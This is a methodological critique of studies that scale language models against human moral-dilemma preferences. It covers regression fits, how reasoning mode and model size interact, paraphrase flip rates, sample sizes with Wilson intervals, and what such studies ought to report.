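The distance *D* falls with size *S* roughly as *S*<sup>−0.10</sup>. Since 10<sup>−0.10</sup> is 0.79, a model ten times larger is about 21% closer to human preferences. Size accounts for half the variation in the logarithm of distance (*R*² = 0.50). In the fullest regression, a model one standard deviation above the predicted distance is 23% further from human preferences than predicted, so an ordinary difference between models of equal size changes the distance about as much as a tenfold difference in size.

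Takemoto then added release date and reasoning mode to the fit. Release date did not improve it (p = 0.76), but reasoning did (p = 0.007), and the benefit of reasoning depended on model size. The fitted coefficients imply that reasoning brings a model with 1 billion parameters 30% closer to people and one with 100 billion 9% closer. They also imply that a tenfold increase in size reduces distance by about 24% in standard models and about 14% in reasoning models, so the single figure of 21% partly reflects the mix of standard and reasoning models in the sample.

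The direction of the trend looks secure. The slope for standard models has only about six degrees of freedom, but its 95% interval still runs from a 17% to a 31% reduction per tenfold increase in scale. The regression only partly adjusts for model family. Its five groups are DeepSeek, Llama, Gemma, Qwen and "Other", which must include the GPT, Claude and Mistral models, so it does not account for differences among those three developers.

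The estimated correlation between family intercepts and family slopes is −1.00, which also suggests a problem with the fit. It forces the lines for all five groups through a single point, at about 13 billion parameters. Developers' models are unlikely to agree at that size and diverge on either side of it. More probably, five groups were too few for the software to estimate the two kinds of variation separately. Mandujano Reyes found a related failure in a simulation. The software estimated the variation between clusters as zero and fitted an ordinary regression without warning, although the clusters did differ.

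The outside estimates of the closed models' sizes come from a paper about detecting errors in medical notes. Random mistakes in these estimates would make the slope too shallow. If the people who made the estimates assigned larger sizes to models that perform better, the slope could be too steep.

The 75 configurations are not independent models either. DeepSeek V3, V3.1 and V3.2 count separately, as do the reasoning-on and reasoning-off settings of the same model. If configurations came in groups of three at the same size, with an intraclass correlation of 0.5, the design effect would be 2. The sample would be equivalent to about 37 independent models, and the standard error of a simple pooled slope would be 41% larger. That would not erase the trend, but the dependence makes the p-value of 1.8 × 10<sup>−13</sup> for the simple correlation meaningless as a measure of the trend's strength.

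Takemoto also used default sampling settings. A higher temperature moves all nine effects towards zero, so it changes the distance from people even if the model's underlying preferences stay the same.

The null result for release date is also limited, because 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, as Takemoto acknowledges. Taken at face value, the estimate is consistent with anything from a 3% reduction in distance per year to a 20% increase. Release date is also a crude stand-in for post-training, which can differ greatly between models released in the same month.

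### Distance from people, chance and spread

A model that chooses at random has effects close to zero on all nine factors, because nothing about the scenario influences its choice. A model that always picks the first option does too, if the option order is random. Both are therefore at a fixed distance from people, equal to the square root of the sum of the squared human effects.

Suppose each factor has an effect of 0.3 on people's answers, which puts random answers at a distance of 0.9 from people's. A small model shares people's preferences exactly but guesses on half the scenarios, so its effects are 0.15 each and its distance is 0.45. A larger model with the same preferences guesses on a tenth of the scenarios, so its distance is 0.09. The distance falls by 80% although the preferences are identical. Some of the real trend could arise this way, even after a researcher excludes models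 that fail a competence check, because a model can pass the check and still guess sometimes.

Whether less random answering explains the improvement depends on where the small models start. Takemoto's size-only fit puts a model with 1 billion parameters at a distance of about 1.4 from people. Random answers would be that far away only if the human effects had a typical size of about 0.46. Takemoto has published the human effects alongside those of each model, so anyone can calculate the distance for random answers and mark it on the plot. Small models well beyond that mark would have definite preferences that differ from people's, so less random answering could not explain their improvement. Preferences can also differ by being too strong. If people have an effect of 0.3 on some factor, a model with an effect of 0.7 is further from them than a model that ignores the factor.

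Takemoto also reports that larger models cluster more tightly around the line, and interprets this as more reliable and consistent moral judgment. Takemoto judged the clustering by eye from the plot, but a formal test would check whether the squared distances from the line shrink with model size. More importantly, the spread is between different models, so it doesn't measure how consistently each one answers. Ten large models could all be at a distance of 0.7 from people while each changed its answer on 30% of reworded dilemmas.

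The design could not detect such flips, because every model received identical prompts. The nine effects would not reveal them either, since they are averages over thousands of scenarios. A model could change many individual verdicts between runs and still produce nearly the same nine numbers.

### Floors, ceilings and the choice of scale

Flip rates cannot fall below zero, which creates a floor effect. A model that flips on 30% of cases can improve by 20 points, but one that flips on 5% can improve by at most 5. If most of the large models in a sample are near zero, the trend flattens there whether or not their sensitivity to wording is still falling. When a study reports consistency instead of flips, the same limit appears as a ceiling. Harder rewordings or more evenly balanced dilemmas raise the large models' flip rates, which makes differences between them measurable.

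A straight line fitted to raw flip rates can predict rates below zero. If the rate is 30% at 1 billion parameters and falls by 4 points per doubling, the line reaches zero at about 180 billion parameters and is negative beyond that. Logistic regression avoids this by fitting the log-odds of a flip instead of the rate. But log-odds magnify differences between rates near zero, so the choice between rates and log-odds can change the answer. The next table shows a small and a large model from each family.

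| Family | Small model flips | Large model flips | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | −10 | −0.41 |
| B | 2% | 6% | +4 | +1.14 |
| Average | – | – | −3 | +0.37 |

The average change in flip rate with model size is negative in percentage points but positive in log-odds. Both calculations are correct. Percentage points reflect how many verdicts change, while log-odds give more weight to proportional changes at low rates, such as the tripling in family B. A claim that holds on only one of these measures should be reported with the measure used.

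Two logistic regressions can give different slopes for the same data if only one includes dilemma effects. With these effects, *β* describes how the log-odds of a flip change on a given dilemma, while without them it describes the change in the log-odds of the overall flip rate. The overall change is smaller because flip rates hardly move on dilemmas that almost always or almost never flip. If the dilemma effects have a standard deviation of 2 log-odds, the slope without them is about a third smaller. Converting both fits into predicted flip rates for a small and a large model makes them comparable.

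The analyst must also choose the shape of the curve. Takemoto describes the relationship between size and distance as a power law, which has an *R*² of 0.50, but a logarithmic curve has an *R*² of 0.47. One *R*² is for the logarithm of distance and the other is for distance itself, so such a small gap is no reason to prefer either curve. The two curves would give different predictions for models much larger than those in the sample.

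### How many dilemmas a flip rate needs

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* tested the hypothesis that rewording would cause a noticeable number of verdict flips within a single model. It rejects the hypothesis because all five frontier models kept their verdict on at least nine of ten paraphrase pairs, with reasoning on and off.

Ten pairs are too few to support that conclusion. A model with a true flip rate of 5% would show no flips in ten pairs 60% of the time, and one with a true flip rate of 20% would show at most one flip 38% of the time. Pooling the results across five models and two reasoning modes gives 6 flips in 100 comparisons, but this is weaker evidence than 100 different pairs would provide. Every comparison used the same ten pairs, so one badly written pair could have caused several of the flips.

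The usual formula for a margin of error is unreliable on samples this small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, note that its interval has zero width when a model gets every question right or every question wrong. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which stays between 0% and 100% and keeps a sensible width in both of those cases.

| Flips observed | Usual 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
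|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 28% |
| 1 of 10 | −9% to 29% | 2% to 40% |
| 10 of 100 | 4% to 16% | 6% to 17% |
| 86 of 860 | 8% to 12% | 8% to 12% |

The last row matches the standard sample-size formula. To estimate a flip rate *p* to within a margin *h* with 95% confidence, a study needs about

*n* = *p*(1 − *p*)(1.96/*h*)²

independent dilemmas. For a rate of 10% and a margin of 2 percentage points, that is about 860. A margin of 5 points needs only about 140. These numbers refer to independent dilemmas, with one pair of wordings each. If the researcher writes ten pairs for each dilemma and *ρ* is 0.3, reaching the same precision as 860 independent dilemmas takes about 320 dilemmas and 3,200 pairs.

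Comparing two models can take fewer dilemmas. A study needs about 430 to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between flip rates of 10% and 5% if the models flip independently of each other. About 150 are enough if the steadier model flips only on dilemmas where the other does too, both models answer the same dilemmas, and the analysis compares their results dilemma by dilemma.

Related dilemmas also reduce the number of independent observations. The study of thinking modes found that reasoning brought the five models closer together on 21 disputed scenarios (p = 0.026). Three of these were versions of one case with different demographic details. Grouping scenarios by their base case left 19 clusters and raised the p-value to 0.038. The study also made about 20 comparisons, and it reports that the result would not survive a correction for them.

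A scaling study can easily make that many comparisons by testing several temperatures, framings and ways of scoring. In Mandujano Reyes's comparison of six models, 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly at the usual threshold, but only 3 did after correction for multiple comparisons. Lin advises researchers to name one or a few main tests before collecting data and to label everything else exploratory.

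### The minimum to report

A reader can judge a slope only if the study publishes the following:

- The number of families, models, dilemmas, wordings and repeats, the unit of analysis, and the intraclass correlation between answers to the same dilemma.
- Each model's size and where the figure comes from, with total and active parameters for mixture-of-experts models, along with its exact version, release date, post-training, reasoning mode and sampling settings.
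- Each model's flip rate with an interval, next to its noise floor, its accuracy on clear cases and its content sensitivity. Excluded models belong in this table too.
- The slope within families and the slope across the pooled sample, both with intervals, in percentage points and in log-odds. A plot should show every family separately and mark the chance level.
- The slope after leaving out each family in turn, then the smallest models, the models with estimated sizes, and all but one version of each model.
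- The main test chosen in advance, and a list of the other outcomes, settings and subsets the researchers tried.
- The exact prompts and the raw answers, so that others can refit the trend.
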